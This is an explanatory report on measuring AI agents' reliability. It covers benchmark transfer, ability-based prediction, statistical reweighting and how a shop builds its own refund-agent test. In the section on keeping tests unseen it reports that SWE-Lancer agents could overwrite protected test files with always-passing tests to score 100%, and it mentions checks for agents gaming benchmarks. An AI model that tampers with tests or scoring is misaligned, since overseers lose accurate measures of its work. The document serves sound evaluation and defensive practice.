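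One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers got a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, since nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Engineering benchmark scores would have been a good guide to this part of the job.

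The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. Both started with an ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial set of data, and gave it up when the result was poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One reviewer described the other paper's reasoning as "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

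Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, and the graders were not neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Still, neither paper was borderline, and both graders were confident. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the failures are probably not due to one model or scaffold.

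A few AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review, including one at a workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

### Where benchmark gains did reach real work

Some benchmark results have carried over well. METR's time-horizon tests put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about an hour. The 18 software tasks in the 2025 comparison took people 1.3 hours on average, and METR's formula, with its usual slope of 0.6, predicts a success rate of about 44% at that length. The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs (95% interval ±19 points). It wrote working code about as often in real projects as on the benchmark, and the gap appeared only when reviewers also looked at tests, documentation and style.

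In the 2026 comparison, maintainers also accepted a larger share of the code from newer models, but the acceptance rate rose by an estimated 9.6 points a year less than the benchmark score (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if only the best model at each date counts. METR calls this weak evidence that real progress is slower.

The best score on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, rose from 47% at its launch in September 2025, as reported by CoinGeek, to 74% the following February. Over roughly the same months, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real commissions, rose only from 2.5% to about 4%. By July it had reached 15.8%, about six times the score at launch. Some of that rise is due to better scaffolds. The newest agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to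 criticise their work, whereas the first ones had an hour and little relevant software.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) also found broad improvement in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, which collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks based on O\*NET. AI systems had improved gradually across many kinds of task at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. All of the tasks were text-based and ones a language model could plausibly handle, so the result is better evidence about office writing than about the design and animation work in the Remote Labor Index.

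## Predicting reliability in a new domain from results elsewhere

A company that hasn't yet tested an agent may have only other people's results to judge it by. Suppose a hotel chain is considering the shop's refund agent. It could rate how demanding its own requests are and compare them with tasks the underlying model has already attempted. It could also recalculate the shop's results for its own mix of requests, or treat those results as a small amount of evidence about how the agent would perform at the hotel. Each method gives a numerical estimate but relies on an assumption that the outside results can't confirm.

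### Demand profiles

A demand profile rates how much a task requires each of several general abilities, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of science. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) developed 18 rating scales and applied them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They gave the same questions to 15 language models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate.

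Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, including attention and understanding what other people think, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. For example, getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, although none of them takes more skill.

Ratings run from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4, and so on, with each level ten times rarer than the last. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces this rule with estimated success rates for the world's population, although a language model helps produce the estimates.

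A prediction takes three steps:

1. GPT-4o rates each question on all 18 scales, using a written description of every level. A 19th number records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. For each language model, a program learns from that model's results which ratings go with success. The program is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.
3. GPT-4o rates a new question, and the program converts the ratings into a chance of success.

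Because the output is a probability for each question, it forecasts the failure pattern as well as the level.

The results for one of the 15 models, a small DeepSeek model, show why the ratings help. Its ability was between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales, meaning it should get about half of the questions at those levels right. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically need levels of 0 to 2 on these scales. On the harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, the levels needed are around 4 or 5, and the model scored 13.3%. Both sets test mathematical reasoning, so the drop could not have been predicted from that label alone.

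The researchers then withheld some tasks, and later whole benchmarks, while the program was learning. The table compares their method with two others that work directly from the text of a question. Discrimination means the same as it did for agents' stated confidence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions from | Discrimination, demand ratings | Calibration error, demand ratings | Discrimination, specially trained language model | Discrimination, word averages |
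|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings predict results on known tasks no better than the trained language model does, but their predictions worsen less on unfamiliar tasks. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something more general than the wording of particular benchmarks.

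The averages hide a large difference between models. In the 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, discrimination for GPT-4o falls only from 0.88 on known tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while for o1 it falls from 0.85 to 0.71. Calibration error for o1 stays below 0.02, so forecasts of its overall accuracy carry over much better than forecasts of which questions it will fail. The researchers think the benchmarks contained too few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. If so, the method may have particular trouble with highly reliable agents, because they produce few failures to learn from.

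According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article on the project for general readers, the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the discrimination score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on known tasks, which is a different measure from accuracy. On new tasks, the discrimination score was 0.85. Accuracy can be high even when discrimination is low, since predicting that o1 would succeed on every question would be right 84% of the time but have a discrimination score of 0.5.

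For a refund agent, a more serious problem is that the study tested models only on text questions with one checkable answer, and the models had no tools and took no actions. The scales also don't account for a company's own rules. A $190 refund and a $210 refund would probably get identical ratings, although the shop's agent has to pass the second one to staff. A forecast of 90% success also doesn't show whether the agent would fail on the same 10% of cases every time.

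### Extensions to jobs and agents

The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, acknowledges that version 1.0 predates much stronger models and agents, and has asked other researchers to help build new versions.

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to jobs. They used existing benchmark questions to profile six AI systems on 18 abilities, and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was to their work. They then combined the profiles and ratings into a suitability score for a job or a single duty.

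The employees rated how important each ability was instead of what level was needed, because rating the demands of individual tasks would have taken too long and most jobs have no dataset of tasks for a language model to rate. A suitability score therefore doesn't show whether a system is good enough for the job. Suppose a job depends 90% on one ability and 10% on another, and a system has level 5 in the first and level 0 in the second. The weighted average would be 4.5 out of 5, even if the job is impossible without the second ability. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which uses to pilot, but say the scores don't replace a pilot. A shop that handles refunds could have the demands of its tasks rated directly, because last month's requests provide the dataset that most jobs lack.

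For agents, the closest work covers only coding. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate an ability for the model ($\theta_m$), another for the scaffold ($\theta_s$), and a difficulty for each task ($\beta$). The chance of success is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta)}}$$

If the model contributes 1.5 to the agent's ability and the scaffold contributes 0.5, the agent has an 88% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance of solving one of difficulty 2. For tasks that no agent has tried, a language model grades features such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires, and a regression estimates the difficulty from those grades.

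The researchers fitted this to three coding benchmarks at a time and predicted results on a fourth. Discrimination, or how well the predictions separated successes from failures, was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, which tests making programs run faster. Using only each model's average success rate gave 0.57 and 0.64, while using difficulties estimated from agents' actual results gave 0.91 on both. The predictions therefore achieved about two fifths of the possible improvement over average success rates, even though all four benchmarks were about programming.

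These figures also make the method look better than it is, because they pool several agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that discrimination can stay high even when the difficulty estimates are worthless, since strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. In Ge and colleagues' own results on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a baseline that gave each agent the same prediction for every task still reached 0.72. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* found that its own difficulty rankings were reliable within known benchmarks but that transfer to unseen ones "remains an open problem".

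Two features of the coding method would cause problems in a refund workflow. First, it uses each task's reference solution and tests, which, combined with the state of the code, raised discrimination on new SWE-bench Verified tasks from 0.79 to 0.85. A customer's request doesn't come with a reference solution. Second, the formula adds model ability and scaffold ability, so it assumes that a better scaffold helps every model equally in log-odds. This assumption worked well on the coding data, but on Online Mind2Web the best scaffold depended on the model. Ge and colleagues expect the assumption to weaken as developers train models together with their own scaffolds. The method also can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that is missing from its data.

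*PACE* (2026) proposes predicting agents' benchmark scores from non-agent tests, which are cheaper to run. The method selects questions whose results track those of agent benchmarks, on the grounds that both depend on overlapping abilities. The general capability factor makes this plausible for average scores. But a single question can't show whether an agent notices a failed payment and recovers from it, so the approach seems less suited to predicting reliability.

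### Reweighting by type of case

The hotel could avoid rating abilities altogether and sort requests by type. If $w_i$ is the share of type $i$ among the hotel's requests and $p_i$ is the success rate the shop measured for that type, the expected success rate at the hotel is

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

In this invented example, the prediction uses the shop's results, broken down by type, and a count of the hotel's requests. Counting the requests takes some work. Complaints about a hotel room correspond to damaged items at the shop.

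| Type of request | Share at the shop | Share at the hotel | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain return or cancellation | 70% | 40% | 96% | 90% |
| Damaged item or room complaint | 20% | 40% | 80% | 88% |
| Split payment | 10% | 20% | 68% | 86% |
| **Success rate at the shop** | | | **90.0%** | **89.2%** |
| **Predicted success rate at the hotel** | | | **84.0%** | **88.4%** |

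The first agent is slightly better at the shop but more than four points worse at the hotel. Reweighting can therefore predict a change in the agents' ranking as well as in their success rates. It also works for pass^k if the shop has measured pass^k separately for each type.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of one set of science-heavy questions correctly. If the set contained many more copies of its 699 hardest questions, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level of difficulty would stay the same.

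The calculation is correct only under two conditions. The first is that the shop has tested every type of request the hotel receives. Suppose 10% of the hotel's requests are about group bookings, which the shop never sees, and the other 90% have the proportions in the table. The known types contribute 75.6 percentage points to the first agent's success rate, and group bookings could add anything from 0 to 10, so the forecast should be a range of 75.6% to 85.6%.

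The second condition is that an agent's success rate on each type of task stays the same in the new setting. If the hotel's booking system made split payments harder, and the first agent's success rate on them fell from 68% to 38%, its overall rate would drop by another six points, to 78%. No one could predict this drop from the shop's data. Changes of this size do occur. For example, GLM-4.5-Air's retail score jumped when a different model simulated the customer.

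Narrower types make the second condition more believable but the first one harder to meet. Three types of request, two languages and three booking systems make 18 combinations to test. Demand profiles, with six levels on each of 18 scales, allow about 100 trillion. No benchmark could cover them all, so the program has to estimate success for combinations it has never seen. Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason why their predictions get worse on new benchmarks.

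Reweighting also gives more influence to request types with little data. If the shop's figures come from 1,000 requests, only 100 of those were split payments, and they count twice as much in the hotel's forecast as in the shop's own rate. For the first agent, the standard error rises from 0.9 percentage points at the shop to 1.5 at the hotel, even if both conditions hold.

### Discounted evidence from another domain

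Suppose the hotel has neither ratings nor a breakdown by type, and knows only that the agent paid out money wrongly in 10 of 500 runs at the shop. That result still seems useful, but counting it as 500 runs at the hotel would be reckless. The hotel can give it less weight by multiplying both numbers by a fraction. If the fraction is one tenth, the result counts as 1 failure in 50 runs. Statisticians call this a power prior.

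The hotel then adds its own results. Suppose it runs 100 of its requests and the agent pays out wrongly in 6. The estimate depends heavily on the discount:

| Weight given to the shop's runs | They count as | Total with the hotel's own runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 6 in 100 | 6.0% |
| 1/10 | 1 in 50 | 7 in 150 | 4.7% |
| 1/5 | 2 in 100 | 8 in 200 | 4.0% |
| 1/2 | 5 in 250 | 11 in 350 | 3.1% |
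| 1 | 10 in 500 | 16 in 600 | 2.7% |

If the hotel accepts a failure rate of up to 4%, the agent passes only at a weight of one fifth or more. A salesperson who chose the weight after seeing the 6 failures could get either result, so the hotel should set the weight before the trial. If the hotel had seen 60 failures in 1,000 runs of its own, the estimate would be above 4% at every weight and the agent would fail.

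Giving the shop's results less weight doesn't correct them for a harder setting. One failure in 50 is still a 2% failure rate, so any positive weight pulls the hotel's estimate towards 2%. If hotel refunds are more difficult, this pulls the estimate in the wrong direction.

The right weight depends on how much failure rates differ between the two settings. If $r$ is the failure rate elsewhere and $s$ is the typical difference from it in the new domain, the outside evidence is worth roughly this many runs (assuming a beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown rate):

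$$n=\frac{r(1-r)}{s^2}-1$$

When $r$ is 2%, a value of 50 runs corresponds to a typical difference of about 2 percentage points. Anyone who discounts the shop's results to one tenth is therefore assuming that the hotel's failure rate will probably be within a few points of the shop's.

Past results from several domains can test such a claim. The four open models with published scores on all parts of τ²-bench failed on average 26% of airline runs. Their scores differed from their airline scores by about 6 points in retail and 33 in telecom (root mean square). By the formula, an airline result would count as much as about 58 runs in retail but less than one in telecom. Four models are far too few for exact values, and random error in the scores probably makes the estimate of 58 too low. Still, the airline evidence deserves moderate weight in retail and almost none in telecom, and a company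 entering a new domain doesn't know which of these cases it is in.

Ge and colleagues measured more directly how much outside evidence helps. They predicted the ability of 30 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified from the results of other agents that used the same model or the same scaffold. The average error was 0.79 on their log-odds scale. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task, an error of that size would mean an estimate of about 80% or 95%. Testing an agent on about 10 randomly chosen tasks was as accurate as the prediction, and after about 40 tasks the prediction no longer gave any advantage. All of this evidence came from the same benchmark, so evidence from another domain would presumably be less useful.

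### The comparison with personnel testing

Employers face a similar problem when they use a general test to choose staff for many jobs. Psychologists once believed they had to validate a test separately for each job and workplace, because studies of the same test gave very different results. In the 1970s, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation was random error from small samples, and that tests of general mental ability predict performance in most jobs. In a 1998 review, they estimated the correlation between scores on these tests and job performance at 0.51.

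In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated correlation between test scores and job performance to 0.31, which cuts the share of variation in performance that the test explains from 26% to about 10%. They disagreed with earlier reviews about a statistical correction. Researchers can only observe the performance of people who got the job, whose test scores may vary less than those of all applicants, and this weakens the correlation. If the correlation is 0.25 among staff and applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely, the standard correction raises it to 0.36. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had made large corrections to many studies in which the spread had hardly narrowed.

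Some of the reasoning behind personnel tests also applies to agents. Small samples can make transfer look worse than it is, as in the maintenance competition, which had only 13 execution entries. Models' scores on different tests rise together, as people's do. The revision is a reason for caution when applying a correlation from models of every size and age to a shortlist of similar ones.

Other grounds for relying on tests of job applicants don't hold for AI systems. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers can assume nearly all adult applicants perceive, reason and communicate well enough for ordinary work. A test then only has to measure how applicants differ. An AI system may have far more factual knowledge than any applicant yet lack an ability that nobody thought to test. Models may also have seen a test's questions in training, which is a much smaller problem with job applicants.

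The population of models is also less stable than that of people. According to the ADeLe Team, the structure of human abilities changes little over time, so a pattern found in one generation of applicants should hold for the next. Models change every few months, and studies of their scores have found one, two or three underlying factors, depending on which models and benchmarks the researchers included. An ability that all current models have, or all lack, doesn't appear as a factor.

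Personnel psychologists could draw on decades of studies that compared test scores with performance in actual jobs, whereas most of the evidence on agents compares one benchmark with another. Even good data from actual jobs would mainly help to rank agents. A correlation of 0.31 or 0.51 between test scores and job performance helps an employer choose between two applicants for a clerk's job, but the employer can't use it to predict how many mistakes either of them would make in a month.

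Employers handle that uncertainty with a probationary period, and Prunty and colleagues see a pilot as the equivalent for AI. An agent is easier to try out than a person in one respect, because a company can run it on a thousand old requests before it handles a live one. The trial also matters more, because every copy of the agent has the same weaknesses, while ten new clerks would make different mistakes.

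## Building a test from the workflow itself

Running an agent on a thousand old requests is cheap, but the shop will get a misleading result if the requests are unusual, the test systems behave differently from the real ones, or the scoring is wrong. It can avoid most of these problems by building the test from its own records.

### Listing the cases and their frequencies

The first step is to draw up an operational profile, a list of case types and how often each occurs. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes the method at AT&T Bell Laboratories as a way to focus development and testing on the functions people use most.

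In *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, Musa and Williams (2014) divide the work into five steps: identify who or what starts each operation, list the operations, have experts review the list, count how often each operation occurs, and convert the counts into proportions. They estimate about half an hour of staff time per operation, so 20 operations would take the shop about ten hours.

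The first of these steps matters even for refunds, because customers don't start every case. The courier's system may report a returned parcel, or a bank may report a disputed payment. A list based only on customers' messages would miss both.

So far the refund agent's requests have fallen into three types: plain returns, damaged or wrong items, and split payments. Suppose the records also show that 10 of the 700 plain returns each month are for more than $200. These returns need their own type because the agent has to pass them to staff. Features such as the customer's language or an attached photograph usually don't need their own type, because if the shop picks requests at random within each type, these features will appear about as often as they do in real life.

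Past records leave out customers who gave up, and they show a successful fraud as an ordinary refund. Staff also make mistakes, so the recorded outcome isn't always the right answer. *SE 350 Software Process & Product Quality*, a set of RIT course slides, cautions that reliability measured this way is only as valid as the profile.

### Taking more of the rare and costly cases

If 1% of requests are high-value refunds, a simple random sample of 300 contains about three on average and has a 5% chance of containing none. With three cases, the measured failure rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

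In Musa's standard example, too, dividing test cases by frequency gives none to a critical operation. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) describes a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Recovery from hardware failure is critical but accounts for only about one operation in a million. When Musa and Williams divide 500 test cases by frequency, fax calls get 85 and hardware recovery gets none.

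Multiplying a critical operation's share by how much stricter its requirement is gives it more test cases. The service as a whole is allowed 100 failures per million calls, but hardware recovery is allowed only 0.025, so its requirement is 4,000 times stricter. With 500 test cases to divide and a share of 0.000001, recovery gets 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases.

Two cases are too few to measure how often an agent fails, though they may be enough to expose a fault in a conventional program, which usually does the same thing every time. The shop should instead test enough cases of each type to estimate its failure rate, then correct for the uneven sample, a method statisticians call stratified sampling. In the invented results below, the last column is each type's share of real requests multiplied by its failure rate.

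| Type of request | Share of requests | Cases in the test | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain return, up to $200 | 69% | 100 | 4 | 4% | 2.8 points |
| Damaged or wrong item | 20% | 75 | 15 | 20% | 4.0 points |
| Split payment | 10% | 75 | 24 | 32% | 3.2 points |
| More than $200 | 1% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.2 points |
| **All** | **100%** | **300** | **53** | **17.7% unweighted** | **10.2% weighted** |

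The agent failed 17.7% of the test cases, but the shop should expect it to fail about 10.2% of real requests. The second figure comes from the same weighted sum that the hotel used to adapt the shop's results to its own mix. Its standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, the same as a plain sample of 300 would give, and the shop also gets 50 high-value cases to study. The shop sees ten such cases a month, so it needs five months of records to find 50.

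Failures on high-value refunds hardly affect the overall rate, but they can cost as much as failures that are far more common. Suppose every failure loses the whole refund, which averages $40 for plain returns and $600 for high-value ones. Each month, the agent would fail on about 28 plain returns, costing about $1,100, and two high-value refunds, costing $1,200. The shop should therefore report each costly type separately as well as include it in the average.

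Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) instead advises programmers choosing a model to start with five to ten common tasks, leave out edge cases, and avoid tasks that every model passes or every model fails. This is a sensible way to compare two models quickly, since a task with the same result for both doesn't help anyone choose. But it can't estimate a failure rate, because it leaves out the easy requests that make up most of the shop's work and the edge cases where failures may be the most expensive.

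### Reproducing the working conditions

The agent should use the same tools in the test as it will in service, or copies that behave the same way. The copy of the order system has to show each order as it stood just before the request arrived, because today's record would include the refund that staff made and would show the agent the answer. The test clock must also be set to the date of the request. Otherwise, a request from March will look too late under the 30-day rule if the test runs in June.

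*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes a checklist that covers many of these details. It recommends fixing the versions of tools, stopping the test if an outside service goes down, and clearing all traces of one task before starting the next. It also recommends a script that completes each task correctly, to prove the task is possible. The shop could write one that repeats the right tool calls for each request.

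When the researchers applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, they found that seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring and all ten had gaps in their reporting. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, also found widespread weaknesses in how well they measure what they are supposed to. It offers eight recommendations and its own checklist.

Some of the shop's rules may not be written down. For example, staff might routinely accept a late return if the courier lost the first parcel. The shop can find such rules by looking for past cases where staff departed from the policy and asking them why. It should either add each rule to the agent's instructions or accept both outcomes in the test. Otherwise, the agent could fail because of a fault in its instructions.

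The test also needs requests that don't go smoothly:

- **Missing information.** A customer asks for a refund on "the blue jacket" but has bought two, so the agent should ask which one.
- **Interrupted steps.** The payment system sends the money but times out before confirming it. The agent should check the payment record, because simply trying again could pay the customer twice.
- **Refusals and handovers.** The agent should refuse a return on day 31 and pass a $201 refund to staff.

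Random tool failures, like those in the earlier robustness tests, won't reliably produce the second case. To produce it, the copied payment system has to record a payment and then withhold the reply.

Cases the agent should refuse work best when each is paired with a nearly identical case it should approve. If the test includes a return on day 31, it should also include one on day 29 that the agent should refund. An agent that always refuses or always refunds will get half of these cases right, but never both cases in a pair.

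### A test built for industrial maintenance

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a test for agents that help maintain machinery such as aircraft engines, bearings and batteries. It has 99 scenarios and 39 specialised tools. An agent might have to predict how long an engine will last, identify a fault, compare the costs of repair and failure, or check a safety standard.

Industrial specialists, a data scientist and a maintenance technician wrote the scenarios in the language of plant staff, without help from a language model. An expert then worked through every scenario with the same tools. Where the right answer required judgement about costs or safety, a second expert worked it out independently, and the team kept only the cases where both agreed. The refund shop could likewise have two staff members independently decide each expected outcome. But it should have a manager decide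 the cases where they disagree, because dropping them all would make the test easier than the job.

Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold completed 80.8% of the scenarios with Claude Opus 4.6 and 64.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues compare these results with a threshold of about 85%, which they describe as typical for unsupervised use in industry. With 99 scenarios, the standard error for Opus is about four percentage points, so its true rate could be above or below that threshold. A single threshold also does not distinguish a slightly early repair from a missed engine fault.

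An average score can hide a complete failure on one kind of work. In a smaller test of 25 scenarios, one agent using the model Mistral Medium got all five questions about costs and safety right but all five predictions of remaining life wrong. It had been truncating the lists of 100 numbers it passed to a tool.

Working conditions greatly affected agents' performance. Without the specialised tools, the success rate with Opus 4.6 fell from 80.8% to 25%. Agents scored 21.3 points lower when they had to find the relevant data than when they received it with the question. On the 24 battery scenarios, Opus succeeded in 91.7% of runs with formally worded questions but only 80.6% with the looser wording of machine operators. A refund test made of neatly written requests could similarly overstate an agent's success.

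*PHMForge* has two weaknesses the shop can avoid. The team revised or dropped any scenario the tools couldn't solve, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether an agent recognises that it can't do a job. The mix of scenarios also reflects which kinds of equipment have good public data, and it includes no pumps or wind turbines, so the 80.8% isn't a forecast for any particular plant.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

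The scoring rule for a refund needs three parts, because each can fail while the other two are fine.

| Part of the rule | Evidence | A run that fails only this part |
|---|---|---|
| Final state of the records | Order and payment records before and after | The agent follows every step and writes a clear reply, but refunds $48 instead of $84 |
| Forbidden actions | Log of tool calls | The agent opens the order before checking identity, then makes the right refund |
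| Quality of the reply | Judgement by staff or a language model | The refund is right, but the customer can't tell when the money will arrive |

A run should pass only if the records are right and the agent took no forbidden action. The shop can report the quality of replies separately, since a polite message doesn't make up for paying the wrong person.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* recommends that a check of the final state accept every correct result and also cover records the agent had no reason to change. If the shop checks only the refunded order, it won't notice if the agent also cancelled one of the customer's other orders.

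The evidence must also prove that the event happened. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a database log. The command could appear in the log without running, and this flaw inflated measured success by 32.5%. A log entry showing that the agent requested a refund is similarly weak evidence that the customer received one.

Programs can check the order of actions as well as the final result. Patel and colleagues cite Gaia2, a test for general assistants, which compares an agent's actions with a human-made chart of the required actions and their order. On 450 hand-labelled runs, its checker had a precision of 0.99 (nearly every run it passed deserved to pass) and a recall of 0.95 (it wrongly rejected about one good run in 20). For refunds, such a chart would put the identity check before the order lookup and the payment before the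 confirmation message.

Before using the rule on a real agent, the shop should try it on deliberately bad ones. One could do nothing, another could refund everybody, and a third could paste the whole order record into every reply. In τ-bench, a few tasks check only whether the reply contains certain text, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass them.

### Checking the scoring against experts

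To check the scoring, two experienced staff members should judge the same runs separately, without knowing which agent produced them or how the rule scored them. The shop can then compare their judgments with each other and with the rule's scores. If the staff members often disagree with each other, an automatic judge can't fix the problem, because the shop hasn't yet decided what a good refund is.

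The share of matching verdicts is a poor measure of agreement when most runs pass. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose staff accept 90 of 100 replies. An LLM judge that accepts all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time, but its alpha is about −0.05. Another judge rejects eight of the ten replies that staff rejected and four of the 90 they accepted. It agrees with staff 94% of the time, but its alpha is 0.70.

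Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 30 of their scenarios. Two experts rated how realistic each scenario was, how well its difficulty was set and whether its answer was correct. Their alpha was 0.78 for realism, 0.74 for difficulty and 0.82 for correctness. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and used the same instructions, the alpha was only 0.61. The model rated the scenarios higher than the experts did for realism and lower for how well their difficulty was set.

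Patel and colleagues treat this result as a warning about LLM judges on leaderboards, but it is better evidence against letting a model decide whether a test is realistic. The model was rating the test scenarios, not an agent's work, and a model could be worse at one than the other. The experts also disagreed with each other on seven of the 30 scenarios, differing by at least two points on a four-point scale for at least one question, and a third expert helped settle these cases.

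For the refund shop, two error rates are more useful than a single alpha: how often the judge accepts a bad reply and how often it rejects a good one. The second judge above accepts 20% of bad replies and rejects 4.4% of good ones. The first rate comes from only ten bad replies, so the shop should collect more bad replies before trusting it.

The shop also has to repeat the check when it changes agents. The judge for the Remote Labor Index, for example, was far too lenient with newer models.

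*Automating ML for Science* (2026) combines several safeguards in a benchmark where agents try to improve published machine-learning methods for science. A separate agent calculates the scores with a standard program, so the agent under test can't supply its own scoring code. Another agent checks each run for attempts to game the test, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human judgement. They say the main gap is the lack of results from human researchers on the same tasks. The refund shop already has human results to compare against, because staff handled the original requests.

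### Keeping the test unseen

An agent must not be able to access the answers during a run. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected file that agents could still overwrite. An agent could replace them with tests that always pass and score 100% without doing the work. The refund shop should keep its expected outcomes on a system that the agent's tools can't access.

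People can also leak the answers by adjusting the agent until it does well on the test. Suppose the shop tries 30 versions of its instructions on the same 300 requests, and every version has a true success rate of 90%. If the versions' errors were independent, the best one would score about 93.5% on average. Real versions tend to fail on many of the same requests, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it.

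The shop should therefore divide its cases into a development set and a final set before anyone starts work on the agent. It can use the development set as often as it likes, but should run the final set only when the agent is ready. If the agent fails and someone reads the failed runs to improve it, those cases belong in the development set from then on. The next final set can come from newer requests, which arrive steadily.

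New requests also reduce the risk that a model saw the answers in training. The shop shouldn't publish its cases, and its contract with the model's provider should rule out training on them. Before the test, the shop has to replace customers' names and card details consistently, so that an order still matches its payment.

### When the test goes out of date

Some changes require a new test, while others need only a new calculation.

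| What has changed | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The mix of requests | Recalculate the overall rate with the new shares |
| The model, scaffold or instructions | Run the same test again |
| A refund rule | Correct the expected outcomes and run it again |
| The order or payment system | Update the copy and run it again |
| A new type of request appears | Add cases of that type and run those |

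If split payments doubled to 20% of requests after Christmas and plain returns fell to 59%, the agent's expected success rate would drop from 89.8% to 87.0%. The shop can calculate this from the failure rates above without running more tests, as long as split payments haven't also become harder.

Changes to the model or the software around it are harder to keep up with. Microsoft says some scaffolds change several times a day, and recommends a test that a team can repeat whenever something changes. The shop can stay on the same versions where the provider allows it, and regularly run a small part of the development set to catch changes it wasn't told about.

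A test can also go out of date while the agent stays the same. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 browser tasks stopped working because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's measured success rate on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. A frozen copy of the shop's systems prevents this, but the copy slowly becomes less like the systems the agent uses in practice.

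Musa and Williams recommend building a record of use into the product so its makers can compare the real operational profile with the one they assumed. Once the refund agent is working, the shop can count requests by type each month and examine any that don't fit the list.

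## How many trials are needed before handing over the work

A test built from the shop's own requests also has to be long enough. Even if the refund agent handles 50 requests without a mistake, it could still make 30 mistakes a month, because an agent that fails 3% of the time has a 22% chance of handling 50 requests correctly.

### What error-free trials prove

If an agent fails each request with probability $p$, its chance of handling $n$ different requests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the shop needs so many trials that an agent failing at rate $p$ would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

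$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure rate of 1%, that takes 299 error-free trials. For 0.1%, it takes 2,995.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answers. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$, so $n$ is about $3/p$. After $n$ error-free trials, the shop can therefore claim a failure rate below about $3/n$, which is 0.5% for 600 trials. In short tests, the shortcut's bound is slightly high. For 20 trials it is 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

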